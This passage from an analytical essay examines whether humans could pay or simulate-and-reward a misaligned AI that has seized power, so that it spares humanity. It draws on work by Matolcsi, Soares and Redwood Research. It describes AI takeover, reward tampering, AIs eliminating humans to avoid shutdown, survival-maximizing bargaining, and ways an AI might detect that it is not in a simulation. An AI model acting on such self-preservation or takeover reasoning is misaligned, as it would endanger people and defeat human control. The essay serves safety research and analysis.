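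If the AI values resources linearly, that also limits how much the payer can ask for. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a payer who offered all its resources could get back at most a ninth of what the AI could use. A one-year delay in the AI's expansion is well below that limit. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its resources by waiting, so the payer would have to offer about nine times that share of its own, or roughly 1,350 galaxies. He thinks enough people care about the survival of their friends and families to contribute that much.

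An AI with linear value will also accept a very small chance of success if the payoff is large enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a choice between a guaranteed utopia for a hundred billion people, mostly around one star, and a 0.001 per cent chance of filling the universe with the best possible lives, with extinction otherwise. A linear view prefers the gamble, which strikes many people as fanatical. This trait can help a payer, because an AI that thinks the payer is unlikely to exist will still trade if the offer is large enough. But it also helps the payer's rivals, because the AI has to consider even a tiny chance that some other simulator will reward it with a trillion galaxies for killing everyone.

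### Capped concern for distant things

A cap on how much the AI values other branches can make every offer too small, as in the earlier example of a capped AI. If the AI values its own planets linearly but everything elsewhere at no more than five of its own planets, an offer is worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to it, which is less than the 0.9 it would give up.

The payer can still ask for less. If the humans could live in habitats built from half the Earth's matter, the AI would give up 0.45 in value, so an offer of five planets, worth 0.5, would succeed. Matolcsi would accept something like this as a last resort. He would give two planets to an AI that killed everyone physically but saved their brains as uploads, meaning working digital copies, and ran them in a virtual environment. He would do so only if his own AI advisers assured him that the copies have experiences like ours.

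A cap of this kind applies to the change the AI brings about, not to the total that exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw the same distinction for human moral views. They object that a view that caps the difference one makes can favor one option even when another gives a better chance of good totals. For example, suppose a coin toss determines whether the universe already contains no planets of paperclips (heads) or ten (tails). A cautious act adds six planets either way. A risky act adds seventeen after heads and destroys four after tails. The risky act is better for totals, because it gives an even chance of six or seventeen planets rather than six or sixteen. But an AI that counts no more than five planets of its own contribution scores the cautious act at 5 and the risky one at (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5. An AI that found this objection convincing might drop the cap, which would probably make it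 easier to pay.

### Diminishing returns in each branch

An AI's concern can also level off at home. Suppose it values x planets of paperclips in any one branch at

v(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100),

and then adds up the branches by weight. On this curve, 100 planets are worth 0.63, 300 are worth 0.95, and no number is worth more than 1. The AI expects to hold 1,000 planets in its own branch, and there are no paperclips in the payer's.

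If the AI gives up one of its 1,000 planets, it loses 0.9 × [v(1,000) − v(999)], or about 0.0000004, in value. Gaining ten planets in the payer's branch is worth 0.1 × v(10), or about 0.0095. The gain is about 23,000 times the loss, compared with only 1.1 times under linear value. The AI would give up the Earth for as little as a 2,400th of a planet, which is roughly a thirtieth of the mass of the Moon.

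For this AI, an offer of ten planets works if d, the degree to which payment depends on the AI's choice, is above 1 in 23,000, whereas with linear value d had to be above 0.9. The payer can therefore be much less reliable, and doubts about whether anyone can bind their descendants matter far less.

Diminishing returns also undermine Soares's calculation. If the AI held 5,000 planets instead of 1,000, losing one would matter so little that it would accept ten in exchange even if the payer's branch had a weight of only 2.6 × 10⁻²³. That result depends on how quickly this curve flattens, but curves that flatten more slowly also reduce the payment needed. Suppose that v(x) = ln(1 + x), which rises without limit, and that the AI holds all 1.5 × 10²¹ planets within reach. At Soares's weight, the payer would have to offer about 87 billion planets for the Earth, less than one galaxy's worth. With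 linear value, the payer would have to offer 25 times as many planets as it could reach.

The bargain is worse if the payer's branch already has many paperclips. The table gives the payment required for an AI with the exponential curve and 1,000 planets of its own, using the original weights.

| Planets of paperclips already in the payer's branch | Price of the Earth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 planets |
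| 500 | 0.06 planets |
| 1,000 | 9.5 planets |
| 1,200 | 110 planets |
| 2,000 | no price is enough |

Once the payer's branch has more than about 1,240 planets of paperclips, everything the payer could add is worth less to the AI than the Earth. A humane civilization would have no reason to make that many, but other AIs far away in the same branch might. If the universe is large, an AI that counts everything in a branch may find that every branch already has more than that. Payment works best with an AI that judges each civilization's territory separately and wants a few hundred planets of paperclips in each.

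Some goals are permanently satisfied by a single success anywhere. An AI that wants at least one giant gold obelisk to exist has what it wants as soon as anyone builds one, and the same is true of Oesterheld's mathematicians once someone has proved their theorem. If the goal has already been met, payment is worth nothing to the AI. But the AI also loses nothing by sparing the Earth, so the goal gives it no reason to harm humans.

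The AI is more likely to refuse payment if it also regards the survival of free humans as bad in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad. An agent that subtracts the bad from the good before applying diminishing returns prefers the first future. An agent that applies diminishing returns to goods and bads separately can prefer the second, because the last five units of good add little while the one unit of bad counts almost in full. If an AI valued things in this second way and already had plenty of paperclips everywhere, it might refuse to leave the humans alone no matter how many planets it was offered.

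### Diminishing returns on the universe-wide total

The result changes again if the AI adds up the paperclips in all branches, weighting each branch, and applies diminishing returns only to the total. Let U be the value of that total, and let B be the background amount, which exists whatever the AI decides about the Earth. B includes paperclips from the AI's other planets and everything that similar AIs make elsewhere.

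The slope of the curve at B, written U′(B), is the value of one more planet at that point. If x is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends,

U(B + x) ≈ U(B) + U′(B)x.

Sparing the Earth takes 0.9 from the weighted total, and a payment of x planets adds 0.1x. The AI's net gain is therefore about U′(B) × (0.1x − 0.9). The slope U′(B) may be tiny, but it multiplies both the gain and the sacrifice, so it doesn't affect the decision. The AI accepts if x is more than 9, as it would if value were linear. If U is the natural logarithm and B is 10²⁰ planets, the straight-line estimate of the value of ten more planets is 10⁻¹⁹, which is wrong by only about one part in 2 × 10¹⁹.

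Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this argument to human values. The observable universe is probably a tiny part of the whole, so even a civilization that filled all the space it could reach would barely change the total value. They conclude that anyone who puts an upper limit on the value of the whole universe should in practice act as though value were linear.

When the amounts are certain, any AI that prefers larger totals accepts the trade because it raises the weighted total, and it does not need the approximation to decide. The shape of the curve matters only when there is risk, for instance if the payer may not exist. Some curves do not become nearly straight even with a large background. On the exponential curve used above, each further hundred planets reduces the slope by 63 per cent, however many there are already. An AI with that curve, facing a 0.9 chance of losing one planet and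 a 0.1 chance of a gain, would ask for a gain of about 9.5 planets, compared with 9 if the curve were straight.

An AI that reasons acausally may see itself as deciding for countless counterparts at once, so the total change it considers may be enormous. The approximation still holds if each counterpart gives up only one planet out of a vast territory, because the change is then a tiny share of the total.

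Something similar happens with goals that concern an average. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study moral theories on which the value of a population is not simply the sum of what each individual contributes. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by average welfare. Suppose Z individuals exist whatever we do and have an average welfare of c. Adding n individuals with welfare w raises the average by

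n(w − c)/(Z + n),

which is close to n(w − c)/Z if Z is much larger than n. The benefit is then proportional to n, as it would be on a theory that adds up each individual's welfare above a critical level c.

Their numerical example compares creating 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 to raising the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. Under average utilitarianism, creating the future people is about twice as important as helping the present ones if nobody else exists. If there are also 10¹³ background individuals with an average welfare of zero, it is about 4,000 times as important. If there are 10²⁰ of them, it is about 40 million times as important, almost exactly the figure the additive theory gives.

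An AI might likewise want the average quality of all statues in the universe to be as high as possible. If the average elsewhere is 6 out of 10, ten planets of statues rated 9 are worth 10 × (9 − 6) = 30 to it. Ten planets of statues rated 5 are worth −10, so that payment would leave the AI worse off. To judge a payment, the payer would need to know how good the statues are in places it has never seen.

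A payer could also influence such an AI by changing the background. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, while the Andromeda galaxy is full of total utilitarians who can send messages but cannot travel. The Andromedans breed quintillions of small, short-lived animals with bland lives and send proof. This moves the average close to zero, and the people of the Milky Way begin to act like total utilitarians. A payer could try the same thing with the AI that cares about statues, making vast numbers of poor statues so that the good ones it offers count for more. However, the payer could not send proof, and the poor statues would have little effect if the universe already contained far more statues than the payer could make.

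If an AI counts only what lies in its own future light cone, the background stays small, but k = 0 and no distant payment could motivate it. Tarsney and Thomas find that this restriction also makes agents with identical theories work against each other. In their example, Alice acts before Bob, and each wants the highest average welfare in their own future.

Suppose Alice and Bob each want to maximize average welfare in their own future, and Alice acts first. She can create one person with welfare 0 who will die before Bob acts, or one with welfare −1 who will live alongside the people Bob creates. Bob can then create one person with welfare 6 or three with welfare 5. If Alice's person has died, Bob creates the one person, and the average in Alice's future is 3. If Alice's person is still alive, Bob creates the three to dilute the effect of the −1, and the average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates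 the person with welfare −1, although she and Bob would both have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by Bob's three. An AI with this kind of goal would have similar conflicts with its later self, whose light cone is different, so it might have a reason to change its goal.

A payment can work in principle if its value to the AI grows in proportion to its size, but this isn't necessary, and an AI with a satiable goal may accept a much smaller payment. The payment is worthless to such an AI if its goal is already satisfied in the payer's branch without the payment, or if one success anywhere satisfies the goal for good and that success has already occurred. Otherwise the payment has some value, though a cap may keep that value below what the AI would give up by sparing the humans.

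### Gains from trade

If both parties value planets linearly, there may be no payment that both would accept. The AI wants more than nine planets for the Earth. A payer who values a planet of people in the losing branch exactly as much as one in its own branch gains 0.9 from saving the Earth and loses 0.1 for each planet it pays, so it will offer fewer than nine. The problem does not arise for a payer like Matolcsi, who puts his friends first, or for an AI with diminishing returns. Even a total utilitarian would gain by paying the AI that would accept a 2,400th of a planet.

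*Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why linear preferences limit the gains from many trades. Suppose two people each own a galaxy, and one values pleasure while the other values freedom. They might agree to fill both galaxies with societies that are blissful and free. Even if these societies were almost perfect by both standards, each person would get only about two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require something almost ideal by the standards of a hundred value systems, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists.

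Much larger gains are possible if the parties also share a goal. In Forethought's main example, a million people own one galaxy each. Each person most wants simulations of themselves, but they all also value some shared good, such as flourishing civilizations, a thousandth as much. If each person acts alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off. The essay calls these shared aims moral public goods, meaning that people want them to exist for moral reasons and benefit from them whether or not they contribute.

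Saving the people in losing branches could be one of these goods. Suppose that ten billion people on the winning side share 15 billion galaxies equally, so that each has 1.5 galaxies, or 150 billion planets. Any of them could pay ten planets without noticing. But if the AI must also be compensated for a year's delay, the price is 1,350 galaxies, far more than any one person owns. Split equally, that is 13,500 planets each, less than a ten-millionth of each person's share. Everyone who cares enough to pay that much would benefit from an agreement, but each would prefer the others to pay.

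Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, and Forethought expects something similar to be necessary in the far future, because voluntary contracts remain vulnerable to free riders even with very advanced technology. According to the essay, agreement would also not help if the people on the winning side gave a fixed share of their income to good causes, as many people do, and did not give more on learning that their money achieves more than they thought. A cheaper rescue would then not lead them to pay more towards it.

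A victorious AI has nobody else on its planet to contribute to a public good, and in Forethought's example a dictator puts nothing towards the shared good. Evidential cooperation could change this. If the AI moves resources from paperclips to something that many correlated agents value, its choice is evidence that they will do the same. Forethought suggests that each unit it gives up could be matched more than 10³⁰ times, and that even a 1 per cent correlation might be enough to matter. If value is linear in resources, a very faint concern for the shared good could then determine how the AI uses almost everything it has. The humans would benefit only if that good included sparing people like them. An AI that shares no goals with anyone has no reason to take part.

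Forethought also gives reasons to expect that whoever controls the far future will have linear preferences. Very rich agents soon satisfy their other desires, so any linear desire they have determines how they spend the rest. People with diminishing returns are also likely to trade distant galaxies, which may turn out to be occupied, for guaranteed resources nearby. The galaxies would then go to people with linear preferences.

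The same reasoning may apply to AIs, and an AI with a satiable goal needs a larger payment if it has even a small linear desire. If the AI with the exponential curve and 1,000 planets also gets 0.001 of value from every planet, losing the Earth takes away about 0.0009 of value, and ten planets in an empty branch add about 0.0105. The gain is then 12 times the loss instead of 23,000 times, but the AI is still much easier to satisfy than a pure paperclip maximizer.

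### An infinite universe

If the universe is infinite, B may be infinite too. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Nick Bostrom considers moral theories that add up all the good and bad in the world. In an infinite world, both totals may be infinite, and in standard arithmetic, adding or subtracting a finite quantity doesn't change an infinite one. So under these theories, it appears that nobody can make the world better or worse.

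A paperclip maximizer would have the same problem. Ten more planets of paperclips would not change an infinite total, and neither would giving up the Earth or building a paperclip factory. The AI would have no reason to accept the payment, or to take over in the first place. An AI that took over to make paperclips must therefore rank infinite worlds by something other than their total number of paperclips.

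A reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* points out that, as Leonard Savage and others showed, anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if they assigned ordinary numbers to states of the universe. But an AI could satisfy these rules with many different sets of numbers, and the size of the payment it would accept for giving up the Earth depends on which set it uses.

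The AI could give each place a share of a fixed total weight, known as a measure. Quantum probabilities do this for branches, but space within a branch may also be infinite. The AI cannot give infinitely many regions of equal size the same weight, because the total would be infinite if that weight were above zero, and no finite payment would have any value if it were zero. Some regions must therefore count for more than others. If the payer's region has a hundredth of the weight of the AI's own, then k = 0.01 and the price rises from nine planets to 900.

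In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden also relies on a measure if there are infinitely many civilizations. He compares helping one's own values by x units with helping a random distant civilization's values by one unit. Without ECL, one should help one's own values if x is greater than f, the average overlap between those values and the values of other civilizations. He guesses that f is about 18 per cent.

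With ECL, the threshold is multiplied by the ratio of one's total acausal influence on all civilizations to the same influence weighted by shared values. Finnveden's rough numbers put this ratio at about 2.5. Both totals grow without limit as more civilizations are added, but their ratio can approach a finite value. Finnveden expects the rest of his mathematics to hold once there is a suitable measure.

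Another approach, sometimes called expansionism, compares two worlds within a growing sphere around some starting point. If the trade gives up one planet here and adds ten in a distant galaxy, the gain is nine in every sphere large enough to contain both places. To include other branches, the AI can multiply the change within the same sphere in each branch by that branch's weight and add the results. The gain is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, as in a finite universe. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians can handle finite changes to an infinite world in a similar way, by adding up how far each affected person's welfare is above or below the average elsewhere.

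An AI that reasons acausally may expect infinitely many counterparts to make the same choice, so the change is infinite. Comparing outcomes within growing spheres often works here too. If nine losing AIs exist for every payer, evenly mixed through space, each group of ten civilizations gives up nine planets and gains ten, so the net gain increases as the sphere grows.

But the method needs a regular pattern. Suppose the trade adds one planet in the nearest shell of space, removes two in the next, adds four in the one after that, removes eight, and so on. The running total is 1, −1, 3, −5, and it keeps changing sign by larger and larger amounts. An AI using this method would find the trade neither better nor worse than refusing. The result can also depend on the starting point, and Tarsney and Thomas accept averages over growing regions only if it does not. Another reader of *On infinite ethics*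 describes expansionism as treating the universe as a limit of bounded ones, and objects that it still runs into problems.

Discounting by distance can make the total finite. If the AI's concern halves with every billion light years, an infinite universe evenly filled with paperclips has the same value that a sphere of them with a radius of about 2.6 billion light years would have without the discount. The AI can then easily rank worlds, but a payer in a far galaxy must offer millions of planets or more, as the earlier examples of fading concern showed. A payer in another branch may avoid this penalty because branches are not separated by distance in space. The payer could build the paperclips at the place in its own branch that corresponds to the AI's location.

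Discounting the future may help less. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) mentions exponential discounting as one way to avoid the paralysis that Bostrom describes. It can make the total value of an endless future finite, but an infinite space still contains infinitely many paperclips at any one moment. The AI would need a further rule for those, and the discount would also mean that a later payment had to be larger to be worth as much to the AI.

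In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom warns that attempts to repair theories that add up value have severe side effects, including "fanaticism". A fanatical agent prefers any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain. A fanatical paperclip maximizer would reject any finite number of planets if it thought refusing gave it a slightly better chance of infinitely many paperclips. A payer with finite resources could not outbid that chance, even if the AI valued paperclips linearly and cared about every branch equally.

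## Reward and survival goals, and payment through simulations

A paperclip maximizer is open to payment because paperclips in another branch still count towards its goal. Matolcsi also considers an AI that cares only about its own survival and reward signal, or about finishing a hard but limited task. Ten planets of paperclips, or of anything else, in another branch are worth nothing to that AI. The payer can still try to influence it by running simulations. If the AI cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, it may itself be the AI that the payer will reward.

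### What these AIs want

In reinforcement learning, developers score an AI's behaviour with a number called a reward, and training strengthens behaviour that led to high rewards. The number stands for something the developers want, such as a correct answer. An AI with a reward-centred goal cares about the number itself or the signal that records it.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, express the usual goal of such an AI as a sum of discounted rewards:

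γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Each reward is part of what the AI perceives. A payer could fill a planet with memory chips that all store the highest possible reward, but the AI would never perceive those numbers, so the sum would stay the same and k = 0 for this AI.

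In practice, a computer program often calculates the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that an AI may have an incentive to tamper with the program's source code or output, much as a person can take a drug to produce pleasure directly. An AI that succeeded would have a reason to care about the far future. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), it could receive the maximum reward at every step, forever, whether or not it did anything humans asked. It would need electricity and spare parts throughout, and it might disempower or eliminate humans so that they could never turn it off.

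Another AI might want reward only for the current episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. Suppose an AI writes a program and then checks it for mistakes, and the developers reward the checking separately. Writing and checking are then separate episodes, so while the AI is writing, it does not care how well it will score for checking. The essay also describes AIs that care only about the rewards following a single action, and AIs that want developers to keep using them even if this means giving up reward.

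An AI that wants to survive values reward only if reward helps it keep running. An AI with a bounded task, such as building one particular bridge, needs to survive only until the bridge is finished. Bridges in another branch do not help it, just as another AI's survival in that branch does not help an AI that wants to survive in this one.

For all these AIs, k is zero unless they regard a distant copy as themselves. If they do, the payer can pay them by keeping a copy's reward at the maximum or by letting the copy finish its bridge.

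### Anthropic capture

Simulations could make payment possible even if the AI cares only about itself and not about its copies. Suppose the payer simulates many worlds in which an AI takes over, and each simulated AI has the same evidence as one that has really taken over. An AI that has really taken over will never receive anything from the payer. But like each of Lewis's two gods, it does not know which one it is, so it could be one of the simulated AIs, which the payer can reward.

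Bostrom called this situation anthropic capture. Anthropic reasoning here means reasoning about which of several possible observers one is. The AI first estimates how likely it is to be in a simulation. It then works out what behaviour the simulators would reward, and compares what it could gain from them with what it would lose in reality by behaving that way. The simulators do not have to exist yet, because expecting them is enough to change the AI's behaviour.

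A limited goal makes this influence stronger. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports an argument that an AI is more likely to act on the belief that it is in a simulation if its objective is "satiable", meaning that the AI can achieve it almost completely. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure to finish its bridge in reality, whether or not it spares the humans. It then has almost no reason to prefer either choice if it is in reality, so even a small chance that it is in a simulation can determine what it does.

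Anyone with enough computing power, including a misaligned AI, could use the same method. In an example from *Safety Cases* (2024), a misaligned AI tells a second AI that it plans to simulate millions of copies of the second AI in its present situation. The misaligned AI adds that the simulation will soon end and that it will punish the second AI for disobeying. The second AI cannot be sure that it is not one of the copies.

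How many simulations the payer needs depends on the weights of the branches. If the losing branches have a weight of 0.9 and the winning ones 0.1, as before, an average of 2.25 simulations in each winning branch gives simulated AIs a total weight of 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.225, compared with 0.9 for real victorious AIs. If the AI counts simulations in this simple way, it has a 0.225 / (0.9 + 0.225) = 20 per cent chance of being in one. Nine simulations per winning branch would raise the chance to 50 per cent.

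A paperclip maximizer cares about the total payment, so it would be equally happy with ten planets in each of a million simulations or ten million planets in one. An AI that wants to survive cares about how likely it is to be in a simulation, so a million simulations give it a much stronger incentive than one. Matolcsi prefers many simulations partly because the first AI to take over may not be a maximizer, and spreading the payment out takes almost no additional resources.

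### The scheme and its terms

In Matolcsi's scheme, the humans who solved alignment simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. Each simulation must seem real to a young AI that can take over its world but has not yet built far more intelligent successors. If computer simulations are not good enough, Matolcsi would use real planets on which life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots watch.

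Once a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. They then want it to rewrite its own code so that it lets humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and interferes only as much as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out.

The AI has to make this change before it is intelligent or well informed enough to discover whether it is in a simulation. If it tries to find out first, the simulators treat that as a failure. The simulators use their own AI to check the new code, and if the commitment is sound, they reveal themselves and pay. If the AI harms the humans or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, they stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run on.

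An AI that has taken over the real world has the same reasons to make the commitment, although nobody appears afterwards to pay it. As it spreads through space, it becomes more confident that it is not in a simulation, because few simulators would simulate such a large world. By then it has bound itself not to harm the humans on Earth.

Matolcsi thinks the simulators can ask much more of an AI with a limited goal. They would want it to build a successor and hand over power to it. The successor would be aligned with humans, except that it may also protect the original AI and leave it room to finish its task. In return, the simulators would guarantee that the original AI survives or achieves its goal. If the AI only spares the humans, they would give it a 50 per cent chance of this. If it does neither and harms the humans unnecessarily, they would give it at most a 25 per cent chance.

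These terms might encourage an AI to take over to collect the reward. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for a highly capable AI that decides not to scheme and lets its developers train its goals away. The simulators would save its code before the training changed it, revive it outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as they would reward an AI that took over and then handed over power.

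Suppose an AI wants only to survive, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in one of these simulations, and is certain it will survive if it is not. Its overall chance of survival is then 80 per cent plus a fifth of whatever chance the simulators give it.

| What the AI does | Survival if in a simulation | Overall survival | Extra danger in reality it would accept, compared with harming the humans |
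|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the humans | 25% | 85% | – |
| Spares them | 50% | 90% | 6.25 percentage points |
| Hands over power | 100% | 100% | 18.75 percentage points |

Sparing the humans adds five percentage points. An AI that does not want more planets gives up almost nothing by sparing them, so it should accept. Handing over power adds another ten points. A paperclip maximizer would refuse these terms, because it would lose nearly all the paperclips it hoped to make if it handed over power.

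The last column of the table matters because humans could be dangerous to the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an AI might eliminate humans to ensure they never turn it off. If leaving them alive reduced its chance of surviving in reality by more than 6.25 percentage points, the coin-toss offer would not be enough. An AI that has already taken over and can watch every human on one planet would probably think the danger is much smaller. Handing over power is riskier, since the AI would depend on its successor to protect it. If it thinks this would reduce its chance of surviving in reality by more than 12.5 percentage points, it does better to keep power and spare the humans.

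### Does the offer amount to a threat?

Without simulations, the AI in the table would be sure to survive. With them, its overall chance of survival is 85 per cent if it harms the humans, 90 per cent if it spares them, and 100 per cent only if it hands over power. In comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that an AI that weighs its experiences by how many instances of it have them would see the offer as a threat. He thinks a sane AI ignores such threats. If the payer can predict this, the payer has no reason to run the simulations, and the AI remains sure to survive.

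Whether the AI is worse off depends on how it counts its instances. Suppose it uses the same weights but adds up the survivors instead of averaging. Without simulations, the total is 0.9. With them, the total is 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.25 = 0.956 if the AI harms the humans, 1.013 if it spares them and 1.125 if it hands over power. Every choice leaves this AI better off than if the payer had done nothing, so the offer is not a threat.

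Matolcsi designed the terms with this objection in mind. He wants every simulated AI to benefit from having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that an AI will not classify the bargain as a threat, so he gives even an uncooperative AI some chance of survival. This answers Soares if the AI cares about the total, but an AI that cares about the average can still object that the simulations lower it.

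Whether the AI cooperates also depends on its decision theory. An AI that reasons causally takes the simulations as given and improves its chances by cooperating. An updateless AI may refuse, because a policy of refusing would discourage the payer from running simulations. Soares objects that if the scheme works only on an AI that is foolish in a particular way, someone first has to make sure the AI is foolish in that way. Matolcsi replies that he is not trying to trick an AI into acting against its interests, and that the first AI to take over may well reason causally.

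### Simulations run by the AI itself

One commenter told Matolcsi that a victorious AI could run its own simulations of societies about to build AI, with just enough detail to fool a young AI. If it did this in enough branches, young AIs would conclude that they were probably not in a simulation run by humans. If the AI won in most branches, it would have far more resources for these simulations than humans would.

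Suppose each victorious AI runs ten simulations and the humans still run 2.25 in each branch they win. The AIs' simulations have a total weight of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a young AI's chance of being in a human simulation falls from 20 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Sparing the humans then improves its chance of survival by only about 0.6 percentage points. To restore the original 20 per cent, the humans would need to run eleven times as many simulations.

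Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources, and that most of the resources would go to giving the AIs in them more than the humans offer. Some humans would give many planets to save the Earth, whereas an AI that values planets linearly would not give up many to gain one. This answer works well for paperclip maximizers but less well for an AI that wants to survive. Keeping an AI running on a small server takes very few resources, so a victorious AI could match the humans' offer.

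Even so, an AI's own simulations give it a reason to harm humans only if those simulations reward harm. If a simulated AI survives in them whatever it does, sparing humans is still slightly better, because it helps in the simulations that humans run. The commenter imagined brief, crude simulations, which are particularly unattractive to an AI that wants to survive, because every copy in them dies when they end.

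Matolcsi himself points out that the AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and grant every copy eternal life. He says the AI might prefer this to handing over power, but that he does not know how to reason about it.

With ten such simulations for each victorious AI and the same weights as before, 98.3 per cent of its instances survive if it harms the humans and 98.9 per cent if it spares them. Handing over power still gives 100 per cent, but its advantage over sparing them shrinks from ten percentage points to about one. An AI that hands over power cannot run these simulations, so reality again accounts for 80 per cent of its instances. If its chance of surviving in reality fell by about 1.4 points, its overall survival rate would fall by 0.8 × 1.4, or about 1.1 points, which is enough to cancel the advantage. Self-simulation thus threatens the more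 ambitious bargain far more than the modest one. Matolcsi likewise expects that sparing the humans would still be worthwhile, since it takes very few resources.

An AI that considers only what its actions cause has little reason to adopt the strategy. Once it has won, it can create copies that believe they are young, but creating them doesn't change where it was when it was young. The strategy appeals mainly to an AI that cares about its copies or treats its later plans as evidence about its present situation.

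### Rival simulators

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs with reward-centred goals often take few resources to satisfy, and that anyone can take advantage of this. Whoever ends up in power could reward past actions or use anthropic capture, so an AI might serve whichever side it expects to win. If it expects another misaligned AI to win, it could have an incentive to help that AI against the humans.

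Suppose our AI believes there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in a simulation run by Matolcsi's humans and a 10 per cent chance that it is in one run by a hostile AI. The hostile AI guarantees survival to any AI that harms the humans and gives the rest a 25 per cent chance. Our AI's overall chance of survival is now 85 per cent if it harms the humans, 82.5 per cent if it spares them and 92.5 per cent if it hands over power. It would no longer spare the humans in return for a 50 per cent chance of survival in their simulation, but it would still accept the full bargain and hand over power.

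This AI wants nothing beyond certain survival, so the humans cannot outbid a rival by offering it more. They would have to run more simulations or improve the terms for sparing the humans. Matolcsi thinks that aligned civilizations have at least as much reason to simulate Earth as unaligned AIs do, and probably more. He doubts that many other kinds of simulator would seem equally likely to the AI, but he admits that the AI might end up with no idea what its simulators want.

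### AIs that reject the simulation hypothesis

An AI may be unmoved because it thinks it can tell reality from a simulation. Soares at first argued, on technical grounds, that it could. The payer does not know exactly which AIs arise in the losing branches, so it has to guess. If its guesses cover vastly more possibilities than really occur, it can simulate only a tiny fraction of them. An AI that really exists would then have almost no chance of being simulated, so it could be confident that it was not in a simulation.

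Soares withdrew this argument after a private discussion with Matolcsi. Simulators would not need to reproduce the particular AI that won elsewhere, as long as no AI could predict any difference in values between the simulated AIs and the real ones. They could, for example, wait until real aliens in their territory were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample.

Soares still thinks that simulation adds little to an open sale. Aliens could reveal themselves, buy an AI's makers from it for one star and give the makers another, instead of hiding and paying the AI two stars for giving its makers one. He expects such sales to have strange results, because aliens may want humans for their own purposes. Matolcsi would run simulations anyway, so that an AI that meets no friendly aliens still has some reason to be careful.

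The simulators' ethics could also help an AI tell that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi insists that simulators should only create beings that will end up glad to have lived. An AI that was always miserable but did not want to die could infer that no decent simulator would have created it, and it might then feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk because he thinks the ethical rule is more important, and he considers such an AI unlikely.

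Other AIs may refuse to give up a real planet for simulators they have never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude would struggle to carry out the complicated plot needed to take over. But he points out that some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously. An AI could be the same, and it would then harm the humans even though sparing them was in its interest.

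An AI that sees no sign of intervention may also gradually become less convinced that it is in a simulation, according to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. The paper suggests that developers could encourage the belief by telling a system that they had simulated its precursors before running them for real. Matolcsi's scheme needs the belief to last only until the AI has rewritten its code, but that could take a while, because the AI must first learn how to bind its own successors reliably.

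### Reward that ends before the payment

The scheme gives no incentive to an AI that wants reward only for the current episode if the payment comes after the episode ends. However, many such AIs would have no reason to take over either. Redwood Research notes that an AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment will hardly have time to disempower humanity first. Takeover becomes a more plausible way to get reward if the AI regards the whole period of its deployment as one long episode, but the simulators would then also have more time to step in.

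The simulators could also pause the simulation when the AI makes its commitment, spend a thousand years checking the new code and then enter a reward at the AI's next step. An AI that counts its own steps would experience no delay. But if the AI takes many steps to rewrite itself, even a modest discount is a problem. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and the same reward at every step, the rewards from step 500 onwards account for only about 0.7 per cent of the total value. The simulators would have to reward the AI's progress instead of waiting until it had finished.

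Short episodes do not completely rule out a takeover. AIs that care about different episodes might work together, and Redwood Research suggests that one ambitious AI could win over the others by promising them reward. The simulators could make counter-offers, but each offer would have to reach its intended AI before that AI's episode ended.

It is also unclear what an AI like this would want after the takeover, when nobody is training it any more. Redwood Research thinks it may behave as though it were still in training, however strong the evidence against this. Such an AI would be easier to influence than one that dismisses simulations, but it would probably imagine the kind of training it had already been through. It would then try to please its old developers, or whoever had replaced them, unless it came to see distant simulators as its trainers.

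### Where the scheme still works

Matolcsi's terms suit an AI that wants its own survival, cares about whichever instance it happens to be, and takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. They also suit an AI that wants high reward for as long as possible, if its goal is about the rewards it perceives. An AI that cares about a particular chip in the real world has no reason to care what happens to it in a simulation, because a simulated chip is not the one it cares about.

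A simulation can satisfy an AI with a bounded task only if the AI can complete that task outside the original world. An AI that wants to carry out a long calculation can do so on the simulators' server, with all the time it needs. An AI that wants to build a bridge on the real Earth gains nothing from a simulated bridge, so it would spare the humans only if they were not in the way.

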